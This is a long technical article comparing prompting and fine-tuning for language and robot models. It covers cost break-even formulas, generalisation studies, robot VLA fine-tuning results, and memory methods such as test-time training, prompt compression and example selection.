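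Time and cost are the other obstacles. When given a video, GPT-6 Astra took about 19 minutes on average to pick up a towel, and Cheng and colleagues saw the robot's two arms collide repeatedly. In one of the Galbot team's simulations, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, or almost three hours in total. The simulator paused during each call, which would not be possible in the real world. On RoboDojo, the model alone used about 23 million tokens per attempt. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses a rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens, which would put the cost at about $23.

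Specialised models are fast but need someone to demonstrate the task, while general models understand instructions but move slowly and clumsily. Ren and colleagues combined the two by having GPT-6 Astra produce the demonstration. Given a picture of the scene and a written instruction, it planned the task in a simulator, where failed attempts do no damage, and produced a checked demonstration in a little over a minute. Any2Act, the specialised model, then followed that demonstration on the real robot. To read simulated images, it needed a small add-on trained on 200 pairs of recordings from other tasks. Average success on the 12 tasks was 59.1%, compared with 65.1% when a person had steered the robot through the demonstration. The six tasks with new skills still needed 20 real demonstrations each.

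## When to prompt and when to fine-tune

Any2Act involved a choice that most people face when they give a generalist model a new task, between putting examples in its prompt and fine-tuning it. The choice depends on how often the model will do the task, how accurate it has to be, whether it will meet cases unlike the examples, and how long it should keep what it has learned. Somebody with 200 customer messages to sort this afternoon should almost certainly put examples in the prompt. A bank that sorts 200,000 a day has good reason to consider fine-tuning.

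### The break-even point

A prompted model reads its examples again for every query. A fine-tuned model reads them many times during training and never again. Suppose that the examples take up $E$ tokens, that input costs $p$ per token, and that the provider charges a fraction $r$ of that price for tokens already in its cache. Fine-tuning costs $F$ once. Handling the question and answer themselves costs $c_1$ on the prompted model and $c_2$ on the fine-tuned one. Over $N$ queries, prompting costs about $N(rEp+c_1)$ and fine-tuning costs $F+Nc_2$. The totals are equal at

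$$N^*=\frac{F}{rEp+c_1-c_2}.$$

This calculation leaves out the first query, where the examples are billed at full price. If the fine-tuned model costs so much to run that the denominator is zero or negative, fine-tuning never pays for itself.

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) provides a realistic case, with a median of 41 examples of about 98 tokens each, or 4,018 tokens in all. Fine-tuning took half an hour on one data-centre chip, which cost about $2 to rent. Including those examples in a GPT-6 Astra prompt costs 4 cents per query at the input price of $10 per million tokens, or 0.4 cents at the cached price of $1. If the rest of the query costs the same on both models, fine-tuning pays for itself after about 50 queries without caching and about 500 with it.

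The $2 doesn't include the engineer's time, which would cost far more even for a few hours, or the cost of running the fine-tuned model. At the same rental price, a chip that runs all day costs $96, which would pay for the cached examples in about 24,000 queries to GPT-6 Astra. For a task with a few hundred queries a day, prompting can therefore stay cheaper indefinitely, unless the chip also does other work. But providers keep a cache only for a limited time, so users who rarely send queries pay the full price for the examples.

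Longer windows change this calculation less than one might expect, because more examples make fine-tuning more expensive too. By the estimate that Liu and colleagues use, training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as using the model. If prices follow the arithmetic, $e$ passes over the examples cost $3eEp$. When the same model is either prompted or fine-tuned, $c_1$ and $c_2$ cancel, and

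$$N^*=\frac{3eEp}{rEp}=\frac{3e}{r}.$$

The break-even point doesn't depend on the number of examples. The 2022 run made about 195 passes over its examples, so it breaks even at 585 queries at full price, or 5,850 if cached tokens cost a tenth as much. These figures are higher than the 50 and 500 above because that comparison was between an expensive prompted model and a small fine-tuned one. Fewer passes are often enough. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 2 models typically did best after 7.5 passes and Llama 3 models after 37. With caching, the break-even points would then be about 225 and 1,110 queries.

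Fine-tuning pays for itself quickly in robotics because a robot queries the model at every timestep. One stacking attempt with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $25, so even a $1,000 training run would break even within 40 attempts.

### A small update against a large prompt

Liu and colleagues call their recipe T-Few. It starts from T0, the instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, and leaves all of those weights alone. Instead, it adds short lists of learned multipliers to each layer. Two of the lists rescale the keys and values, so that attention becomes

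$$o=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(l_k\odot K)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right)(l_v\odot V),$$

where $l_k$ and $l_v$ are the learned lists and $\odot$ multiplies each key or value by its list, number by number. A third list rescales numbers in the part of the layer that follows attention. The multipliers start at 1, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged until training moves them. They take up 4.2 MB, compared with 41.5 GB for T0, so the multipliers for 10,000 tasks would need about as much space as one more copy of the model.

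Liu and colleagues tested T-Few on nine datasets from task types not used to train T0, and compared it with models given a similar number of examples in their prompts.

| Model | How it received the task | Median accuracy | Trillions of operations per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few (11 billion weights) | Fine-tuning on the examples | 72.4% | 1.1 |
| T0 (11 billion) | Instruction only | 66.9% | 1.1 |
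| T5+LM, the model under T0 (11 billion) | Examples in the prompt | 49.6% | 45 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Examples in the prompt | 66.6% | 1,400 |

The whole training run took about as much arithmetic as 19 prompted queries to GPT-3. If GPT-3's examples were cached, it would equal about 780 queries by the same counts. With caching, nearly all of the remaining difference comes from GPT-3's size rather than its examples.

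The accuracy figures also combine the effects of the method and the model. T0 matched GPT-3 before it had seen any examples, and fine-tuning then added 5.5 points. T0 did worse with examples in its prompt than with none, so it wasn't a fair test of prompting. But T-Few also did well on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, scoring 75.8% against 73.5% for people and 62.7% for GPT-3.

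GPT-3 is weaker than the models people can prompt today, so T-Few may not beat them. This kind of comparison has become more relevant, though, because many users cannot fine-tune the strongest commercial models and have to choose between prompting one of them and fine-tuning a smaller open model.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

The choice between prompting and fine-tuning depends on how much the model learns from each, as well as on cost. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put invented facts in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them for 200 to 1,000 steps. They then asked questions that required the model to reverse or combine the facts. Without these facts, the original model did no better than chance, so its pretraining cannot have supplied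 the answers.

One dataset had 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four options. With the facts in its prompt, the model answered nearly every question correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing would have scored about 25%. The training data also included celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those because it had learned to end sentences with their names.

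A second set contained 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting still beat fine-tuning, but by less, perhaps because the nonsense words made the prompt harder to use. Prompting also got much worse on the celebrity set when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense.

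A third set had 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and the model had to pick the conclusion that follows. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and prompting did much better than fine-tuning. On a larger set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning got some of the reversals right, possibly because other facts in the articles pointed to the right answer, but prompting still did moderately better. Neither method did well on categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

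As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues propose having the model do the reasoning before fine-tuning. They put the training material in its context and asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, then fine-tuned it on the original material plus the new text. On the celebrity test, this did about as well as prompting, and on several of the other tests it did better. The developer pays for these inferences once, while a prompted model has to make them again for every query.

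Some details limit how well these results generalize. On the largest sets, Lampinen and colleagues gave the prompted model only an eighth of the documents, because it performed worse with longer prompts. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with prompting than with ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including the combined statements. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a newer model, and 2026 models are probably better at using long prompts.

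### Equal numbers of examples

Ghosh and colleagues ran the closest comparison from 2026, though on a different kind of task. They invented languages whose sentences are strings of digits, letters or rare tokens built by fixed grammar rules. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, and tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with one mistake. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

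With fine-tuning, every model eventually scored above 0.99, usually by about 512 strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the most that fit into every model's context window, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Given the same number of examples, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting for most models, and the gap widened as the number of examples increased. Repeating the strings in the prompt lowered scores, although fine-tuning works by making repeated passes over the same examples.

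When Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar rules after the model had learned the language, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both coped only with the variant closest to the original. Fine-tuning's advantage was therefore limited to producing more of the original language.

That fits the celebrity results reasonably well, because there the test questions ran in the opposite direction from the training text. The two studies agree less on procedures. Lampinen and colleagues also taught Gemini a made-up version of differentiation, in which, for example, a sine turns into a "meep". Prompting did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Most of Ghosh and colleagues' models did not show this early lead for prompting. This may be because none of their models had more than 13 billion weights or any instruction tuning,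 and both papers found that small models can be poor at learning from a prompt.

### Reliability on a real job

For robots, the usual reason to fine-tune is that prompting fails too often. GEN-1.5 averaged 59% success from one demonstration. At that rate, a robot packing 1,000 phones a day would leave 410 for people to deal with. Generalist AI's earlier model, GEN-1, announced in April 2026, reached 99% success on several tasks after training on about an hour of robot data for each. The company had pretrained GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing its sensors, with no robot recordings, so the model had to learn both the task and the robot from that hour.

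| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist AI's advertised averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match the figures for these three tasks, which the company chose itself. The company says GEN-1 does not reach such rates on every task it has tried. The gains also cannot be credited to fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, because the recipe includes reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. The table does show that an hour of data was far too little for a network without pretraining.

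With an easier task and enough data, a network trained from scratch can catch up with a pretrained one. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) had a cheap robot arm put a green ball into a basket and ignore two red ones. The table compares π0.5, a pretrained VLA, with ACT, a much smaller network trained from scratch except for the part that processes images.

| Demonstrations | ACT, from scratch | π0.5, fine-tuned |
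|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 25 | – | 28 of 40 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | About 70% |

At 17 seconds each, 100 demonstrations are less than half an hour of recording. ACT's lead at that point is uncertain and comes from one task on one arm. Cowling also trained π0.5 for only 6,000 steps, while its developers' examples use 20,000 or more, so longer training might have improved its best performance.

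Cowling's results also show that fine-tuning can fail. When π0.5 was adapted by training small add-on matrices, 0.065% of the model's size, it succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When the whole part of the model that produces movements was trained, it succeeded in 130 of 200. T-Few's multipliers are even smaller, about 0.01% of T0's size, but they were enough for sorting text and answering questions. Updates this small may be able to select among abilities a model already has, but not teach it to control an unfamiliar arm.

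Other comparisons mostly favour pretraining. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a study at the Toyota Research Institute in which a fine-tuned model matched a single-task model with three to five times less data. In *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026), 75 hours of simulated practice followed by one or two hours of real data beat training from scratch on five tasks, including hanging mugs and playing Jenga. But the benefit depends on the pretraining. In *VLA Foundry* (2026), fine-tuning beat single-task training when the model was built on a strong vision-language model, but did worse when that vision-language model was weaker. *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that networks trained from scratch overtook a pretrained one on some datasets after 1,000 to 5,000 samples.

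Models that score similarly on the training task can also differ when conditions change. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) compares versions of a robot model that had the same fine-tuning but different amounts of pretraining on robot data, including none. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, the version without robot pretraining scored 94.7%, and the others scored between 98.1% and 99.0%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes and instructions, the version without robot pretraining scored 57.2%, and the version with the most scored 93.7%. In the Toyota study, too, pretraining helped more when conditions differed from those in training.

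The number of demonstrations needed for fine-tuning also depends on the model, and a model's other scores are a poor guide to it. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six VLAs on LIBERO. On one group of ten tasks, five of the six reached 97% to 99% success with all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, or about five per task, success ranged from 31% to 94%, with π0.5 the highest. Among Nvidia's GR00T models, the older N1.5 needed less data than N1.6 and N1.7 on three of the four groups of tasks, although the newer models are supposed to be better without fine-tuning. These tests were all in simulation, but they suggest that a buyer with little data should test candidates on a small sample before choosing one.

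### What stays after the task

A user can delete a bad example from a prompt in seconds, but the side effects of fine-tuning last as long as the skill it adds. *PriorVLA* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a whole robot model can make it too specialised and weaken what it learned in pretraining.

One way to prevent this is to include the old tasks in the fine-tuning data. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) describes a method in which the original model first controls the new robot to perform tasks from its pretraining. The developers then fine-tune the model on recordings of these attempts mixed with human demonstrations of the new task, and the resulting model can do both the old and new tasks.

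Another option is to freeze part of the network. Chand and Villa Floran repeated their fine-tuning on two groups of tasks with the vision and language part frozen, so only the part that produces movements could change. The three newest GR00T models lost at most 6 points, while the two π models lost between 23 and 56. Nvidia also kept GR00T's vision and language part mostly frozen in pretraining, whereas Physical Intelligence trained both parts of the π models together. That may be why the two parts of the π models could not adapt separately, but the two families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

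T-Few avoids the problem for a different reason. Its multipliers apply only when someone switches them on, and a single batch of queries can mix tasks that use different sets. If one set harms the model's other abilities, other queries can be run without that set.

### Choosing for a particular task

Prompting suits a task that will run a few hundred times, changes from week to week, or requires conclusions that the examples don't state. A prompt is also quick to try, and its failures show whether the model lacks a fact, which a better prompt may supply, or can't perform a movement, which probably requires training.

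Fine-tuning makes sense when a stable task brings thousands of queries that resemble the training examples, or when prompting has stopped improving before reaching the success rate the job needs. If the training material is a set of facts, it should also state them in reverse and include their consequences. If there is plenty of data for one narrow task and the conditions of use won't change much, a small network trained from scratch is also worth testing.

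A developer can also choose between prompting and fine-tuning task by task. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to BEHAVIOR, a competition in simulated housework, that relied mainly on a fine-tuned policy based on π0.5. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with tools, could solve some of the tasks that this policy could not, so the final entry used it for 14 tasks.

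## Methods between prompting and fine-tuning

Several methods between prompting and fine-tuning let a model use more experience than fits in its context window. Some temporarily change a few weights for one task, and others compress, select or divide the material put in the context. They differ mainly in what information each discards.

Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, had a two-armed robot assemble a toy called Gear Bot. The robot fits a gear and two wheels to each side of the chassis, turning it over after each side, then adds the head and drives the toy with a remote control. The ten stages take about five minutes. At Gato's rate for real block stacking, five minutes of camera images and joint readings come to about 936,000 tokens. That would nearly fill a million-token window, and even a cache as compact as Qwen3.6-27B's would need 61 GB. The robot cannot simply drop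 this history, because several stages look alike on camera. Models with little or no memory made the wrong movements or skipped stages.

### Weights that change while the robot works

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights by gradient descent on the input it receives while in use. RoboTTT (July 2026) does this in small networks added to Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Scott Reed, the first author of the Gato paper, co-wrote RoboTTT.

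Instead of storing every earlier key and value, as ordinary attention does, RoboTTT trains a small network $f_W$ to produce the value when it receives the key, and then discards both. At timestep $t$, with key $k_t$, value $v_t$ and query $q_t$, it computes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_W\big\lVert f_W(k_t)-v_t\big\rVert^2\Big|_{W=W_{t-1}},\qquad o_t=f_{W_t}(q_t).$$

The first equation takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces the error on the newest pair. The second passes the current query through the updated network, whose output $o_t$ goes to the rest of the model.

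Suppose the network is a single number, so that $f_W(k)=Wk$, with $W=0$ at the start and $\eta=0.1$. If the robot keeps seeing a scene with key 1 and value 1, $W$ goes to 0.2, then 0.36, and reaches 0.89 after ten steps. Each repetition changes $W$ less, which suits a camera that delivers nearly the same picture 30 times a second. But if the same key then arrives with value 0, each step reduces $W$ by a fifth. A real network has millions of weights and can store many associations separately, but new ones can still overwrite old ones.

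The weights $W$, called fast weights, take up the same memory after five minutes as after one second, so response time does not grow. All other weights stay fixed during the task, and the next attempt starts from the same initial values, $W_0$.

Pretraining has to find a $W_0$, and a way of computing keys and values, that make these updates useful. It runs the updates along a recorded sequence, measures the error in the predicted actions, and backpropagates through the updates to adjust both. Backpropagating through thousands of timesteps would take too much memory, so Jiang and colleagues cut each sequence into segments. The fast weights carry over between segments, but backpropagation stops at each boundary, so training memory depends on the length of a segment, not on the length of the whole sequence.

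### From 1,000 timesteps to 8,000

Jiang and colleagues pretrained versions of RoboTTT on sequences of up to 8,000 timesteps, or about four and a half minutes. They then fine-tuned each version on five to eight hours of robot recordings for each of three assembly tasks, so none of the scores comes from a frozen model given a new task.

The scores give partial credit for each completed stage. Averaged over the three tasks, the version pretrained with 1,000 timesteps scored 43.9% and the one with 8,000 scored 71.5%. The gain is 27.6 points, or 63% in relative terms, which matches the main text but not the 62% in the abstract. GR00T with a single past frame scored 45.6%, so the version with a memory of 1,000 timesteps did no better.

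The researchers also changed the batch size, cutting each training batch from 64 sequences to 16 for sequences above 4,000 timesteps. With sequences eight times as long, each step could still cover up to twice as much recording. But extra data alone is unlikely to explain the gains from longer sequences, because a rival design called GDN did not improve with length. GDN also has a fixed-size memory, but updates it by a simpler rule without gradient descent.

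The table shows how often each final model completed a whole task. The second task involves a toy car, and the third involves an electrical circuit.

| Model | Gear Bot | Pup Go Car | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 2 of 10 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| GDN | 0 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| GR00T with one past frame | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| GR00T without memory | 0 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

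RoboTTT was the only model that ever finished Gear Bot, but it still failed in eight attempts out of ten.

The circuit task also tested learning from a demonstration. It has about 80 configurations, which differ in the components and the order of assembly. The model trained on 20 of them, using human videos paired with robot recordings, and was tested on configurations from the other 60. The instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build. After one video of a person building the circuit by hand, RoboTTT succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GDN in none.

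With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The result is close to the 13 of 20 that RoboTTT achieved when the instruction named the configuration, so the video worked about as well as a written description. Choosing one of 80 configurations takes less than seven bits of information. The model had already learned to handle the components from six hours of recordings, so the task combined familiar skills in a new way.

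Fast weights can also store the robot's own mistakes. On the toy car task, people corrected the robot during 100 attempts. Training only on the corrections raised the scores of RoboTTT and GDN by 13% on average. When the mistakes also went into the memory, as context rather than as actions to imitate, the gain was 33%. RoboTTT learned, for example, to lift the drill and try again after missing a screw.

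### Test-time training in language models

Language-model researchers had used a different method, also called test-time training, to solve ARC puzzles. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model briefly and separately on each puzzle. Jacob Andreas, a co-author, had doubted that Gato's successors would soon adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

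A puzzle comes with two to seven solved examples. The method hides one, asks the model to solve it from the others, and repeats this with each example in turn. Flipping and rotating the grids and changing their colours gives up to 250 practice problems. The model trains on these by adjusting a small add-on matrix, which is discarded after the model answers the real question. On the 400 public puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights, already trained on artificial puzzles of the same type, from 18.3% to 47.1%. A hundred puzzles took about 12 hours on one data-centre chip. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), this approach became dominant among that year's entries that used language models.

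The examples of an ARC puzzle fit easily into a prompt, so context length did not limit the model. Taking gradient steps on the same examples improved results beyond prompting alone, much as ten steps did for GEN-1.5. But when Akyürek and colleagues trained a smaller model on each input and output separately, without the other examples in the prompt, it solved 38% fewer puzzles.

Fast weights for long text work more like those in RoboTTT. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with an attention window of only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step to better predict the text it has just read. Given 128,000 tokens of a book, it predicted the next token slightly better than a model with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast.

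The test-time-trained model could not recall exact details, however. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time and the test-time-trained one 6%. The 8,000-token window covers 6.25% of the text, so the test-time-trained model probably found the key only when it was inside the window. The updates seem to have stored the subject and style of the text but not an irrelevant number. A demonstration can contain details of that kind, such as which of four identical screws to tighten first.

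### Compressing the examples

Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*, shorten the main model's prompt and keep its weights frozen. Their method, MemCom, uses two more copies of the model. One processes all the examples. The other holds a fixed number of memory tokens, which collect information from the first copy at every layer. The main model then attends to these tokens instead of the examples.

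The obvious alternative is to delete examples until the prompt is short enough. The table compares the two methods for Mistral-7B, starting from about 6,000 tokens of examples. TREC-Coarse, a task of sorting questions by type, has only six possible answers.

| Tokens kept | Banking-77, fewer examples | Banking-77, MemCom | TREC-Coarse, fewer examples | TREC-Coarse, MemCom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, about 6,000 | 83.5% | – | 86.6% | – |
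| A third | 74.8% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| A sixth | 59.2% | 75.4% | 82.2% | 86.2% |
| An eighth | 54.1% | 75.4% | 82.9% | 83.3% |

An eighth of the prompt holds about 28 Banking-77 examples, so most of the 77 intents have none. Compression helps there because the compressed prompt keeps some information from every example. On a task with only six categories, a short list of examples already covers them all, so compression adds little. Compression can also lower scores. On one test with the smaller Gemma2-2B, keeping a third of the prompt as plain examples scored 65.0%, while compressing the prompt to the same length scored 53.8%.

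Khatri and colleagues also tried summarising, answering questions and arithmetic, but the number of examples made little difference to these tasks even without compression. Compression worsened translation from languages with little text, because the model needs the exact words. Training the compressor takes 80 to 160 billion tokens of ordinary text, but no data from the task itself. Eightfold compression would not have solved Gato's problem with 500 demonstrations, because their 31 million tokens would still come to about 4 million.

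### Choosing examples for each query

Another way to save space is to keep all the examples outside the context window and load only those that suit the current query. AdapShot, by Ou and colleagues, chooses both which examples to load and how many. Their tests also showed that adding more examples can hurt performance.

The software processes each example once in advance and stores its keys and values. When a question arrives, it ranks the examples by how strongly the question attends to them and adds them in that order, a few at a time. After each group, it asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer, measures how evenly the probability is split between "yes" and "no", and stops if the split is uneven enough. For one reading-comprehension question, 4 to 24 examples were not enough, but 28 were.

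Because the examples were stored separately, each one's keys carry position numbers that start from zero. With rotary encodings, the software can correct this by rotating the keys to match their new positions, without rerunning the model. Without this correction, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 64.9% to 45.6%.

With Qwen2.5-7B, AdapShot beat the best fixed number of examples on all seven tasks and ran about five times as fast as a prompt with 512 examples. With a smaller Llama model, it did worse on two of three tasks, though only slightly on one. The stopping rule measures how certain the model is, not which answer it gives, so a confident "no" would end the search just as a confident "yes" does.

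Selection keeps the chosen examples in full, but its results depend on how well the examples are ranked. It suits tasks where a few similar cases are enough, as with customer messages. It works poorly for questions about the whole collection, such as how many messages mention a lost card.

### Splitting the input among copies of the model

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about a whole document by dividing it. The model has one tool that reads a stretch of the document and another that starts a fresh copy of the model with a prompt that the first copy writes. No copy uses more than 8,000 tokens of context. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter addresses the same problem more simply, by summarising older text when the window fills up.

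The hard part is deciding what the copies should report. Suppose the question is how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper noun than without. A section may be split between two copies, so neither can answer "yes" or "no" for it. Each has to report both counts for each section, and a copy higher up adds up each count across the copies. Untrained models did this badly and sometimes passed the original question to a copy unchanged. Sandlund therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, on artificial examples of dividing tasks this way.

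The comparison model, GPT-5.4, received the whole document in a million-token window. The test, OOLONG-synth, requires computing totals and making comparisons across hundreds of small items.

| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole document | Small model, 8,000 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.718 | 0.606 |
| 40,000 | 0.600 | 0.535 |
| 80,000 | 0.539 | 0.561 |
| 160,000 | 0.556 | 0.464 |
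| 320,000 | 0.479 | 0.470 |

Sandlund describes the small model as equal to GPT-5.4 above 40,000 tokens. That holds at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, but at 160,000 the small model scored nine points lower. Each score is based on 30 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The small model caught up mainly because GPT-5.4 got worse with length, which is another sign that a model's effective context length can be much shorter than its context window.

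On RULER, an older and easier test, GPT-5.4 stayed ahead of the small model, scoring 0.954 against 0.858 at 320,000 tokens. The small model found every planted item at every length, a task on which the test-time-trained language model had failed. But the small model's score for listing a document's most common words fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. A word can be common overall without standing out in any one stretch, and if a copy of the model leaves it out of its report, the word can't be recovered later.

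### The five-minute task under each method

Of these methods, only RoboTTT's has been tried on Gear Bot. The other rows of the table are calculations of what would happen to the same 936,000 tokens under each method.

| Method | What the robot still has after five minutes | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| The last 30 seconds, as in GEN-1.5 | Every image since the ninth stage or so | Everything earlier |
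| Fast weights | Traces of the whole attempt, such as which stages are done | Exact images and details that training gave no reason to store |
| Eightfold compression | About 117,000 memory tokens covering every stage | Fine detail, such as the exact position of a part |
| Selection by similarity | Full images of the moments most like the present one | The order of events, and possibly which side of the chassis is which |
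| Copies reading 8,000 tokens each | Written reports on at least 117 stretches | Anything the copies did not report, and too much time for live control |

Selection is risky here because the two sides of the chassis look alike, so the most similar image may come from the wrong side. The copies could still help before the robot starts, for example by turning a long demonstration into a list of steps.

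*RoboMME* (2026) measures some of these trade-offs by adding different kinds of memory to the VLA π0.5 and testing it on 16 simulated tasks that require memory, such as counting repetitions or finding a hidden object. *T²Mem* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares *RoboMME*'s results with those of its own fast-weight method.

| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Plain fast weights | 22.4% |
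| Subgoals written by a model | 32.7% |
| Sampled frames | 44.5% |
| T²Mem's fast weights | 56.8% |
| Perfect subgoals from the simulator | 84.1% |
| People | 90.5% |

Plain fast weights barely helped. On PatternLock and RouteStick, two tasks that require imitation, they reached at most 4% and 7%, while sampled frames reached 54% and 67%. T²Mem used the same kind of update but did much better because its training alternates between improving what the memory stores and improving how the robot uses it. The subgoals show that a short text can contain nearly all the information a robot needs, if someone writes the right text.

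GPT-6 Astra scored 92.1% with the whole episode in context and a separate program planning its movements, apparently on the same tasks, since the human score is the same in both cases. The comparison is unequal, but it suggests that keeping the whole record in context is hard to beat when the record fits in the window and the robot can wait.

Where the record does not fit, the methods can work together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies*, combine stored frames with fast weights. They first train a network to reconstruct past moments from the current image and the stored frames. If $y$ represents a past moment and $\hat y$ is its reconstruction, the fast weights learn to hold only the remainder,

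$$r=y-\hat y.$$

The fast weights then use no capacity on what the frames already show. On real robots, this raised task progress by 10% to 26.5%, and one robot kept going through a three-minute, eight-stage job of putting things away.
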